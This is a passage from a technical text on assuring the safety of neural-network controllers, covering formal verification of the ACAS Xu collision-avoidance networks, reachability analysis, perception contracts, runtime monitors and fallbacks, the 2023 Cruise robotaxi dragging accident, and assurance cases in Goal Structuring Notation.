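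But the formula treats successive outputs as independent. The helicopter model in the thesis uses the last 12 seconds of flight data to predict how the aircraft's position will change over the next 10 seconds, so successive predictions use almost the same input. Dalla Corte regards independence as a strong assumption and leaves the conversion out of the main proposal.

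## Proving safety over a whole set of states

Tests can only sample the situations a controller will meet. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every state in a chosen set. The proof may concern the network alone or the whole system that the network controls, but a proof about the network alone does not show that the system is safe.

### Network properties and closed-loop safety

Suppose a small trained policy controls the yard vehicle's brakes and receives only two numbers, the distance to the nearest person and the vehicle's speed. A network property might be that whenever the person is less than 30 m away and the vehicle is moving, the policy commands a deceleration of at least 2 m/s². Such properties have the form "for every input in this set, the output stays in that range". They concern a single run of the network and involve no physics, so the policy could satisfy this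 one and the vehicle could still hit someone who was too close for it to stop in time.

A closed-loop proof shows that the vehicle cannot reach an unsafe state from any permitted starting state, however many times the policy runs. It therefore requires a model of how the vehicle responds to commands.

Both proofs require engineers to write down the set of inputs or states. This is easy for a distance and a speed but not for camera images, so the best-known proofs concern controllers with a few numerical inputs.

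### One step of reachability analysis

The *reachable set* contains every state that the system can get to from a given set of starting states. Suppose the yard vehicle is on wet ground, 29 to 30 m from a person and travelling at 9 to 10 m/s. The policy chooses a command once a second, and a verification tool has shown that the resulting deceleration *a* is always between 2 and 2.5 m/s². Leaving out the half-second delay for simplicity, the speed *v* and distance *s* one second later are

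*v*′ = *v* − *a* and *s*′ = *s* − *v* + *a*/2.

The new speed is at least 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 m/s and at most 10 − 2 = 8 m/s. The new distance is at least 29 − 10 + 1 = 20 m and at most 30 − 9 + 1.25 = 22.25 m. Repeating the step gives minimum distances of 13, 8, 5 and 4 m, and by then the vehicle has stopped. This proves that from any of the infinitely many starting states, the vehicle stops at least 4 m short.

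The ranges also include combinations that cannot occur. A vehicle that is 20 m away after one second must have started at 10 m/s and braked at 2 m/s², so its speed is 8 m/s, but the ranges also allow 6.5 m/s. Extra states like this never make the analysis miss a real collision, but they can accumulate from step to step until it reports a collision that could not happen.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. For the yard vehicle, one candidate is the set of all states in which *s* is at least *v*²/4, the distance needed to stop at 2 m/s². On the edge of this set, braking at 2 m/s² keeps the vehicle on the edge, and braking harder moves it inside. If the policy always brakes at 2 m/s² or more on the edge, a vehicle that starts in the set can never hit a stationary person, no matter how long it drives. A policy that acts only once a second needs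 some extra margin. A well-chosen invariant set thus reduces a question about the closed loop to one about the network alone.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a similar approach for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. It takes limits on the controller's commands that earlier researchers had proved safe for an unlimited time, and checks whether a network's commands stay within them. Each check took 47 to 300 seconds and either verified the network or listed all the counterexamples.

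### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance which turn is best in each situation and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 MB, to approximate an early version of the table.

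The system selects a network according to its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and both speeds. It then scores five options: "clear of conflict", and a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to either side. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

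*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal nodes that compute max(0, *x*), so each node either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once every node is fixed in one of these two states, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The algorithm searches for an input that violates the property, and splits a node into its two cases only when other steps have repeatedly failed. After it had split about a tenth of the nodes, the rest often had only one possible state. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the set.

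| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3. Intruder close, directly ahead and approaching: advises a turn | 42 | Held for all |
| 4. Intruder close, directly ahead and moving away more slowly: advises a turn | 42 | Held for all |
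| 7. Large vertical separation: never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: advises the same turn or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in one region each | 1 each | Held |

Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The failure of property 8 showed that the network did disagree with the table, which they expected retraining to correct. Checking property 6 on one network took about 50 hours. The program used rounded arithmetic, so its results are not quite strict proofs.

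Proving a property of a network may establish little about collisions, as Property 3 shows. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with each aircraft flying towards the other at 960 ft/s or more. They would meet in less than a second. The networks give sensible advice in this region, but it comes too late to help because even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time.

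### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They defined an unsafe state as one in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation. Every encounter had to begin more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. They then worked backwards:

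1. Divide the unsafe states into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which means the cell is unreachable, or until one lies outside the system's range, which means an encounter can end in a near collision.
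5. Replay any such encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If it turns out to be safe, repeat the analysis with a finer grid.

With about 1.27 million cells, the method usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in the replay. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, which began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range but could not escape in time. A longer range might prevent this. Another case was more worrying, because the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

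Random simulation would have misled a developer about which speeds were safe. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, and in the near collisions that occurred, the avoiding aircraft never flew faster than 452 ft/s. Working backwards, they found a near collision at 882 ft/s. A developer who relied on the simulations might have limited the operational design domain to speeds above 500 ft/s, which would still have included the near collision at 882 ft/s.

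### Which assumptions decided the result

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows advice exactly and immediately. These favourable assumptions strengthen their negative result, because the near collisions can't be blamed on sensor noise or a slow pilot, but the same assumptions would weaken a proof of safety.

The range of speeds mattered most. When Bak and Tran limited the avoiding aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, they proved that the rounded version of the system was safe, and the proof took about 32 minutes. That range begins at about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof has little practical use. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they again found a case in which the original networks allowed a near collision.

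Julian and Kochenderfer had already obtained closed-loop guarantees for simplified versions of the system in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Bak and Tran describe an earlier analysis of the horizontal version that fixed the two speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s. Bak and Tran used the same speeds and proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in about a minute. The networks that failed over the full range of speeds could therefore have passed if the analysts had checked a narrow enough range.

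The proof also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,200 ft/s could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran explain that enlarging the sets of states would cover the time between checks.

A proof also sets a stricter standard than most acceptance criteria, because a single unsafe path makes it fail. In the simulations at equal altitude, about 17 in every 1.5 million encounters ended in a near collision, a rate of roughly 10⁻⁵ that a regulator might accept. An assessor who receives an unsafe path as a counterexample still needs to know how often aircraft meet in that way.

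### Repairing the networks or keeping the table

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a correction step that forces a network's output to satisfy given input-output constraints. All 36 ACAS Xu networks that had violated their constraints satisfied them afterwards. But the step enforces only the constraints it is given, and the closed-loop failures show that the ten properties leave out a lot.

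Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the right advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of states that required a turn, where the advice matters most. Some disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong turn in place of a weak one.

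*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a hybrid design that keeps part of the table as a safeguard. The team divided the states into boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network's possible advice in each box was consistent with the table. Where the tools could not confirm this, the system kept the table's entries. In operation, it uses the network only when the current state is not among the retained entries. The analysis covered 304,000 boxes, all with the same pair of speeds and with the aircraft at equal altitude.

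*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a simpler version for two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. The developers ran the networks on every point in the tables and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. They trained the networks on the whole table because the networks only had to memorise it and did not need to generalise.

| System | Points where the networks are right | Size of networks | Size of stored corrections |
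|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system stores a correction wherever the networks disagree with the table, so it matches the table at every grid point. Worse networks only require more corrections. The generalisation gap that EASA asks developers to estimate is therefore zero on the grid. Between grid points, the system rounds to the nearest one, and the guarantee does not cover the effect of this rounding. The horizontal system also fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s. With the full range of speeds and distances, each horizontal table would have roughly 10,000 times as many states.

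Boniol and colleagues store the table's advice in binary decision diagrams instead of a network. Each diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. The five diagrams total about 12 MB, compared with 944 MB for each original table, and reproduce the advice exactly. But they omit the scores, which the system needs when there is more than one intruder. Developers who already have a complete table should try exact compression like this before training a network.

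A controller that matches the table is proven safe only if the table is safe. Boniol and colleagues found that the tables can advise a strong turn despite a large vertical separation if the previous advice was a weak turn. This advice violates property 7 in a case that Katz and colleagues did not test. The table may be wrong or the property may be too strict, and we cannot determine which by proof.

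### Perception contracts

Nobody can list all the images a camera might produce, but engineers can divide the problem with a *perception contract*, which specifies how large an error the perception model may make in each state.

Suppose the yard vehicle's controller brakes when the model reports a person within 30 m. On wet ground, the vehicle needs 25 m to stop. When the person is really 25 m away, the model may therefore overestimate the distance by at most 5 m. On dry ground, the vehicle needs only 15 m, so the contract can allow an overestimate of 15 m when the person is 15 m away. At 60 m, it can allow any overestimate at all. (Underestimates cause false braking and need limits of their own.)

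The engineers then prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the model satisfies the contract, and test separately whether it does. The proof involves only distances, speeds and braking, but the tests involve images, so their result is statistical. The yard's developers would have to count each breach of the contract as a failure when checking against the target of 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per encounter. This is conservative, because a breach need not cause a collision.

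Researchers often test such methods on runway taxiing with TaxiNet, a neural network that uses onboard camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple control law then steers the aircraft using those two estimates. A contract for TaxiNet would allow larger errors near the centreline than near the runway's edge, where the aircraft has less room to recover.

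### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with perception errors

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, studied a taxiing network with the same task. They treated the camera, perception model and controller as one system. Its only outside inputs are perception errors and physical disturbances, and they assumed that both always take their worst permitted values.

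Let *l*(*x*) be the safety margin in state *x*, which for taxiing is the distance to the edge of the runway. The method calculates

*V*(*x*) is the smallest value of *l* that the system can reach from *x* within the time limit, under the worst permitted errors and disturbances.

If *V*(*x*) is positive, the system is safe when it starts at *x*. The states where *V* is zero or negative form the *backward reachable tube*, the set of starting states from which the worst case leads to failure. A computer calculates *V* on a grid of states by solving a differential equation backwards in time from the end of the period.

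The aircraft taxied at 5 m/s for 20 seconds, starting on the centreline, and failed if it strayed 10 m to either side. Lin and colleagues set the error limits from the network's errors on flight simulator images. The aircraft was safe when the limits covered 99.68 percent of the observed errors. When they covered 99.7 percent, the aircraft could leave the runway under the original controller but remained safe with other steering settings. Each calculation took at most 2 seconds on one graphics processor.

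The remaining 0.32 percent of images have errors outside the limits. If the camera takes ten images a second, a 20-second run has 200 images, including an average of 0.6 with such errors. A single bad image would be very unlikely to push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof does not cover a run that contains one. Lin and colleagues also used the same limits everywhere on the runway, whereas a perception contract could vary them with the aircraft's position.

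Their other test case was a simulated rover that avoids obstacles in the dark. Its position error could grow by 0.1 m in each direction for every second that its headlights were off. One version used a planning algorithm, and another used a neural network trained to imitate it. Calculating limits on the controllers' commands took about 30 minutes, and calculating *V* took another 20 seconds. For the planning algorithm, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid state, but these missed many unsafe states that the proof method had found. They then used the results to switch on the headlights only when the rover needed them to stay safe.

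NNV 2.0 is a tool that encloses the reachable states in geometric shapes. In a simplified rover problem, the region it marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the new method's, and the ratio grew with the length of the run as extra states accumulated in the shapes. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the new method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

### What a proof leaves open

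A proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine. The yard calculation assumed a deceleration of at least 2 m/s². If standing water reduces it to 1.7 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs 29.4 m to stop and can hit a person 29 m away, even though the proof contains no mistake. Engineers therefore have to measure braking in each condition and model its uncertainty.

The sensor model is usually weaker than the physical one. Lin and colleagues assumed that the estimated state equals the true state plus a bounded error. Wide enough bounds can cover any error, but the bounds for taxiing came from simulated images, and water drops on a real lens could cause larger errors. The proof cannot show when an error exceeds the bounds, though a runtime monitor may detect some of these cases.

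The boundaries of the condition under which a proof holds need the same scrutiny as those of an operational design domain. Bak and Tran's proof holds at 1,000 ft/s, yet they found a near collision at 964 ft/s. An operator who relied on such a proof would need a speed measurement accurate enough to keep the aircraft within the speeds the proof covers.

Size remains a practical limit. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which had originally taken days. Harder questions about the same 300-node networks can still take too long. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates limits on how often a property fails, which is closer to what an acceptance criterion requires. One of the methods it was compared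 with ran out of time on every ACAS Xu problem. To guard against their own errors, some tools also produce a proof that another program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that one such tool, a version of Marabou, could handle only some of the competition's problems.

Methods that only run the network, such as Bak and Tran's, can handle a network of any size, but they work only when it has few inputs. Even if each pixel is either black or white, there are about 10³⁰ possible images of 10 by 10 pixels. Grids of states also grow quickly as variables are added. The taxiing analysis used about a million grid points for three state variables, and two more variables at the same resolution would require about 10 billion.

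## Runtime monitors and fallback actions

Proofs and test results depend on assumptions about grip, sensor error and operating conditions, some of which may stop being true while the vehicle is operating. A runtime monitor checks these assumptions during that time. In an arrangement called runtime assurance, or the simplex architecture, the learned controller stays in control as long as every check passes. If a check fails, a switch disconnects the learned controller and a simpler fallback controller takes over. The Safety Cage on the InnoCube satellite worked this way.

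The fallback may be as simple as applying the brakes, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. It needs its own safe invariant set. If the monitor always switches to the fallback before the vehicle leaves that set, engineers don't have to prove the learned controller correct.

Some designs adjust a command instead of replacing the controller. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), written by the founder of the company STATE16, describes safety filters that substitute the nearest command within the permitted limits. It also lists five possible decisions about a proposed action: allow it, modify it, block it, start a fallback or refer it to a person.

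### The latest safe moment to switch

Suppose the monitor needs a time *t*ₘ to detect a problem, the switch needs *t*ₛ, and the fallback needs *t*_f to take effect and then slows the vehicle at a rate *a*. When the problem first becomes detectable, the vehicle must be at least this far from the person:

*s* = *v*(*t*ₘ + *t*ₛ + *t*_f) + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 10 m/s, the yard vehicle covers 7 m during the assumed 0.3 s for detection, 0.1 s for switching and 0.3 s for the brakes to build up pressure. Braking takes another 20 m on wet ground and 10 m on dry, so the limits are 27 m and 17 m.

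The monitor also has to give a healthy controller time to act. If building brake pressure takes up 0.3 s of the controller's usual half-second delay, the controller issues its braking command 0.2 s after a person comes into view. If the person comes into view at 30 m, the controller issues the command at 28 m. On wet ground, that leaves 0.1 s before the monitor's 27 m limit, compared with 1.1 s on dry ground.

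A monitor therefore cannot prevent some failures. If a person comes into view between 25 and 29 m away on wet ground, a working controller stops in time, but a monitor that waits to see whether the controller brakes will act too late. A monitor that brakes without waiting can stop in time at distances down to 27 m, but it will override a controller that was about to brake anyway. If the fallback brakes at only 2 m/s² because the load might shift, the limit on wet ground rises to 32 m, and the monitor cannot stop in time for a person first in view at 30 m.

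A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a latency of 0.25 s and braking at 1.6 m/s², needs 0.95 m of clear floor to stop with a 0.2 m margin. If an obstruction reduces the reliably known clearance to 0.8 m, the monitor should block the movement however confident the model is. If the monitor relied on an out-of-date map that showed more free space, it would allow the same movement. This is a silent failure, because the robot keeps operating normally with false information about its surroundings.

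### Four things to monitor

| What the monitor checks | Example in the yard | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety limits | Radar distance against the stopping distance at the current speed | A person the radar does not detect, or less grip than the calculation assumes |
| The boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) | Rain, light, temperature and brake condition | Errors inside the domain |
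| Unfamiliar inputs | Similarity of the camera image to the training images | Familiar-looking images that the model gets wrong |
| Model uncertainty | The model's confidence, or disagreement among several models | Confident errors |

A check on physical limits relates most directly to harm. It works whether the controller reacts late because of low sun, an overloaded computer or a poor training set, but it needs trustworthy measurements of distance and speed. The other checks give indirect evidence. For example, a check for unfamiliar images can raise an alarm when there is no danger, or accept a familiar image in which the model overlooks a person.

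*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for recognising inputs that differ from the training data. It illustrates the possible gaps with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the system's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training set may contain too few examples. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training data covered, and a monitor that only measures similarity to that data will probably raise no alarm in this case.

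Detectors also differ in how much they depend on the model. Hodge and colleagues call a detector a "filter" if it is part of the model and uses the model's own features, and a "wrapper" if it is a separate algorithm around the model. A filter needs less computation, but its performance depends on the model's. A wrapper's results can be more independent of the model, though developers often have to build the wrapper for one specific model.

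The review recommends measurable requirements, such as a maximum false positive rate at a stated detection rate, rather than a requirement that the detector be "robust". The limits have to be strict, because at ten images a second, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent gives the yard vehicle 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three flagged images in a row would remove some of these alarms but delay the response by 0.2 s, which is twice the time to spare on wet ground.

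Published results give an assessor little reason to trust a detector without testing it on the system's own data. One comparison in the review covered five ways of scoring unfamiliar images. None was best on every data set and model, and the best overall was the model's highest class probability. Another study tested 20 detectors on models whose training data contained wrong labels. The detectors performed clearly worse, and many could not separate familiar images that the model had misclassified from unfamiliar ones. Hodge and colleagues also consider two common ways of estimating model uncertainty inadequate for most safety-critical uses during operation: comparing the predictions of several models, and repeating a prediction with random parts of the network switched off.

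Image-based checks cannot reveal worn tyres. For trained policies, the review distinguishes changes in what the sensors report, such as nightfall, from changes in how the machine responds, such as lower tyre friction. Some detectors identify the second kind by predicting the machine's next state and comparing the prediction with what happens. In the yard, such a detector could show that a braking command of 2.5 m/s² had produced only 2 m/s², but only after the vehicle had braked.

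Developers can also combine uncertainty with measured conditions. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for the obstacle detector of a self-parking car. They trace each hazard back to conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed, then link these conditions with the uncertainty in the data and model in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that depend on one another. During operation, the network uses current measurements to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, and also gives the uncertainty of that estimate.

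Their example also shows a danger in learning the ODD's limits from data. They refined the limits with rules learned from simulated runs. At speeds above about 57 km/h in very heavy rain, these rules count the car as inside its ODD only if visibility is 2,615 m or less. There is no apparent physical reason why better visibility should put the car outside its ODD, so an engineer should review such rules before a monitor enforces them.

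### Correcting the perception model's output

A monitor can also leave the controller in charge and make its input more cautious. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, turn a perception contract around. Instead of limiting the model's error in each true state, the reversed contract gives, for each output, the set of true states that could have produced it. The method has three steps:

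1. Take the perception model's output and look up the possible true states.
2. Choose the riskiest of them from which the vehicle can still stay safe.
3. Give that state to the ordinary controller as if it were the measurement.

If the yard vehicle's model reports a person at 33 m in rain, and the true distance could be anywhere from 26 to 36 m, the controller would act as though the person were at 26 m.

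Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, with a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. They learned the reversed contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and model outputs, using a neural network that produces a range of answers. The 54 test scenarios combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three steering controllers. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather with the learned perception models. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe (73 percent), and the corrected car took on average 2.8 percent longer than a car with perfect perception.

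In the other 12, the true state at some point lay outside the set the network had predicted. The mathematical guarantee requires the set to contain the true state every time, but it did so for only 91.2 percent of the test data. The results also depended on the steering controller. Each of the three controllers had 15 unsafe scenarios, and the correction recovered all 15 with one, 12 with another and six with the third. A developer who changed only the steering controller would therefore have to test the correction again.

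Miao and colleagues chose the bad weather deliberately, so 73 percent is not the share of failures the method would prevent in service. The method also assumes that an action safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the others. In the yard, braking for a person at 26 m also protects one at 36 m, but braking may not be safe with a truck close behind.

### When a caught error need not count

The log should include every caught error, but an assessor may leave one out of the failure count if the monitor caught it in time and the fallback was safe in the condition where it took over. The assessor must count the monitor's misses and false alarms.

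Let λ be the controller's failure rate, *c* the share of its failures that the monitor catches in time, and *f* the share of those in which the fallback works. The remaining failure rate is

λ(1 − *cf*).

The yard vehicle's controller fails in 10⁻³ of wet encounters, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁴. If a monitor with its own radar catches 95 percent of these failures and the fallback always works, the wet rate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the limit. With a dry rate of 10⁻⁵ and 10 percent of encounters on wet ground, the overall rate is then 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. This meets the target of 2 × 10⁻⁵ even if the monitor catches no failures on dry ground.

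Now suppose the monitor uses the same camera as the controller. Water on the lens that hides a person from the controller often hides them from the monitor too, and the monitor misses 60 percent of the controller's failures in wet cases. The wet failure rate is then 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times the limit, and the vehicle fails qualification.

Developers who test the controller and the monitor separately might not notice that both tend to miss the same people. The monitor could overlook only 5 percent of all people and still overlook 60 percent of those the controller misses. Calculating how often both fail together requires the second figure, which testers can measure only in encounters where the controller has failed.

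A monitor with its own sensor can still fail from the same cause as the controller, because the two may share training images, a computer, a power supply or an estimate of grip. If a faulty rain sensor reports dry ground, the radar monitor will use the 17 m dry-ground limit on wet ground. Braking then begins 10 m from the person, and the vehicle hits them at 7.1 m/s.

Developers also need evidence that the fallback works. If the monitor catches 95 percent of failures, the fallback has to work in at least 94.7 percent of those cases to meet the wet limit. False alarms count against the separate allowance for false braking. If the monitor brakes needlessly in one encounter in 1,000, and a truck is too close behind in one of every 50 such cases, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per encounter, which equals the entire target for late and missed detections.

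To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor catches at least 90 percent of wet failures, testers need to see it catch 29 in a row. At one failure per 1,000 wet encounters, that takes about 29,000 encounters, almost as many as they would need to test the whole vehicle against the limit. Testers can save time by producing failures on purpose, but only if those failures resemble the natural ones. For example, a monitor that catches every frozen output may still miss failures that occur when a wet lens obscures a person.

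### No fallback is safe everywhere

| Fallback | Where it helps | Where it adds danger |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | A person ahead and nothing close behind | A truck 8 m behind |
| Brake gently | A load that might shift | A person 30 m ahead on wet ground |
| Stay still | A person close to or under the vehicle | A rail crossing or an emergency exit |
| Drive slowly to a parking bay | A failing camera in an empty part of the yard | A person under the vehicle |
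| Ask a remote operator | A vehicle that has already stopped safely | A collision three seconds away |

Developers need to choose a fallback for each condition and test whether it is the right choice, as well as whether the system can carry it out. The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, used five degraded states of increasing severity, according to an investigation report it made public (Cruise, 2024). With the mildest malfunction, a car could finish its shift. More serious ones led it to return to base, pull over, or slow down gradually while steering out of danger. After a total loss of its main driving system, it would stop quickly in its lane.

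The ladder ranked malfunctions by how well the car could still drive. This ranking helps select a manoeuvre the car can perform, but it does not show whether the manoeuvre is safe for people nearby. A separate collision program selected the response after an impact, and on 2 October 2023 it selected the wrong one.

### The Cruise accident

The accident involved an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi at night in San Francisco. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the published reports. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

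| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | A pedestrian whom the robotaxi is tracking enters a crossing against the signal |
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 s | The robotaxi classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | It commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
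| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 s | A check on wheel rotation triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 6 m further on |

The robotaxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan and checked whether either would cross its path, but not whether they might collide with each other. Because its brakes took time to respond, it could have avoided her only by commanding them at least 0.78 s before impact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the robotaxi had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time, and that it ignored an obvious emergency a few feet away.

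The fallback action caused the dragging. The collision program treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so losing the "pedestrian" label did not change its response. The response did depend on the location of the impact. The program used an inaccurate track of her position and classified the collision as a side impact, so it ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and drove on. Cruise reported that its internal analysis found the same causes.

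The dragged woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. A check on wheel rotation ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's movement, one wheel's rotation drifted out of step with the others, and the car entered a degraded state that made it stop. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m. The check could not recognise a person, but because it did not use the cameras, the perception system's mistake did not affect it.

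The fallback also acted sooner than it needed to, after waiting only a twentieth of a second. A moving vehicle has limited time to switch to a fallback, but this one had already stopped, and staying there would only have blocked a lane. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman argues that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including under the vehicle, and that a short wait for remote help is worth the disruption. Earlier robotaxi breakdowns had blocked San Francisco's streets and drawn heavy criticism, which may have encouraged designers to make the car clear the lane quickly.

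A fallback should bring the car to a stopped state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. A test that checked only whether the car detected a collision and reached the outermost lane could have passed the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware or software fault behind the accident, so fault injection alone might not have revealed the problem either, and the fallback tests needed to include a person lying in front of the car.

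Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault in Cruise's collision program. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the program could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles, so the expected number of such events was between 0.05 and 0.5. Cruise changed the program in a recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road safety regulator's investigation, records Cruise's statement that the updated car would have stayed still.

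### Robots that fall without power

An industrial robot arm with brakes on its joints normally holds its position when someone cuts the power. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power, its joints may go limp, and a part that falls freely from one metre lands after 0.45 s at 4.4 m/s. Anyone next to the robot may therefore be safer if its power stays on.

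The robot's balance also limits how long the switch can take. Engineers often model a standing robot as an upside-down pendulum. With its centre of mass one metre up, an uncorrected lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 s. If the centre of mass starts 2 cm off balance and the foot extends 10 cm in that direction, the robot has about 0.32 × ln(10/2) = 0.5 s before it can no longer recover by pressing with its feet. Detection, switching and the fallback's first correction must all fit into that time, or the robot has to take a step.

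A legged robot needs power, working joint sensors and a balance controller to stand still. If the balance controller is itself a trained policy, the fallback may depend on the component that the monitor has just rejected. Developers can add a conventional balance controller, or make the robot kneel before its power goes off. Kneeling takes time and floor space, and it may be impossible on stairs or with a person against the robot's legs. Developers can also require the monitor to have evidence about terrain and balance before the robot may act.

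Existing machinery rules are hard to apply to robots that need active control to stay stable. Under IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, an emergency stop must either remove power immediately or bring the machine to a controlled stop and then remove power. The second option can work if the robot has time to sit down before the power is removed. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots of this type. Without an agreed safe state, a developer can keep people out of the area that the robot or its load could hit in a fall.

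## Writing the assurance case

The yard vehicle's developers now have brake tests, failure rates and a monitor. An assessor still needs to know how these support the claim that the vehicle is safe enough for the yard. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that other people can check it.

### Claims, evidence and inference

Many engineers draw an assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim goes in a rectangle at the top, for example "The yard vehicle is safe enough to work on dry ground". A rounded rectangle beside it holds the context, such as the site map and the operational design domain (ODD). An ellipse marked "A" holds an assumption, perhaps that the workshop replaces worn tyres. Below the claim, a parallelogram describes the strategy for dividing it into smaller claims, which are divided further until a single piece of evidence, such as a brake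 test report, can support each one directly. Evidence goes in a circle, and a small diamond under a claim means that the claim has not yet been developed.

The lines between the boxes represent inferences, which can be weak even when every box is correct. Suppose the claim that the vehicle stops in time rests on two smaller claims, that the brakes can slow it at 5 m/s² and that the model detects people promptly. Both could be true and the vehicle could still hit someone if an overloaded computer passed on the braking command too late. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call an inference deductive if the smaller claims guarantee the larger one, and inductive if they only make it likely. To make this inference deductive, the developers would have to add a claim about the computer's delay and another that nothing else can delay the braking. The last claim needs its own evidence,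 such as a hazard analysis.

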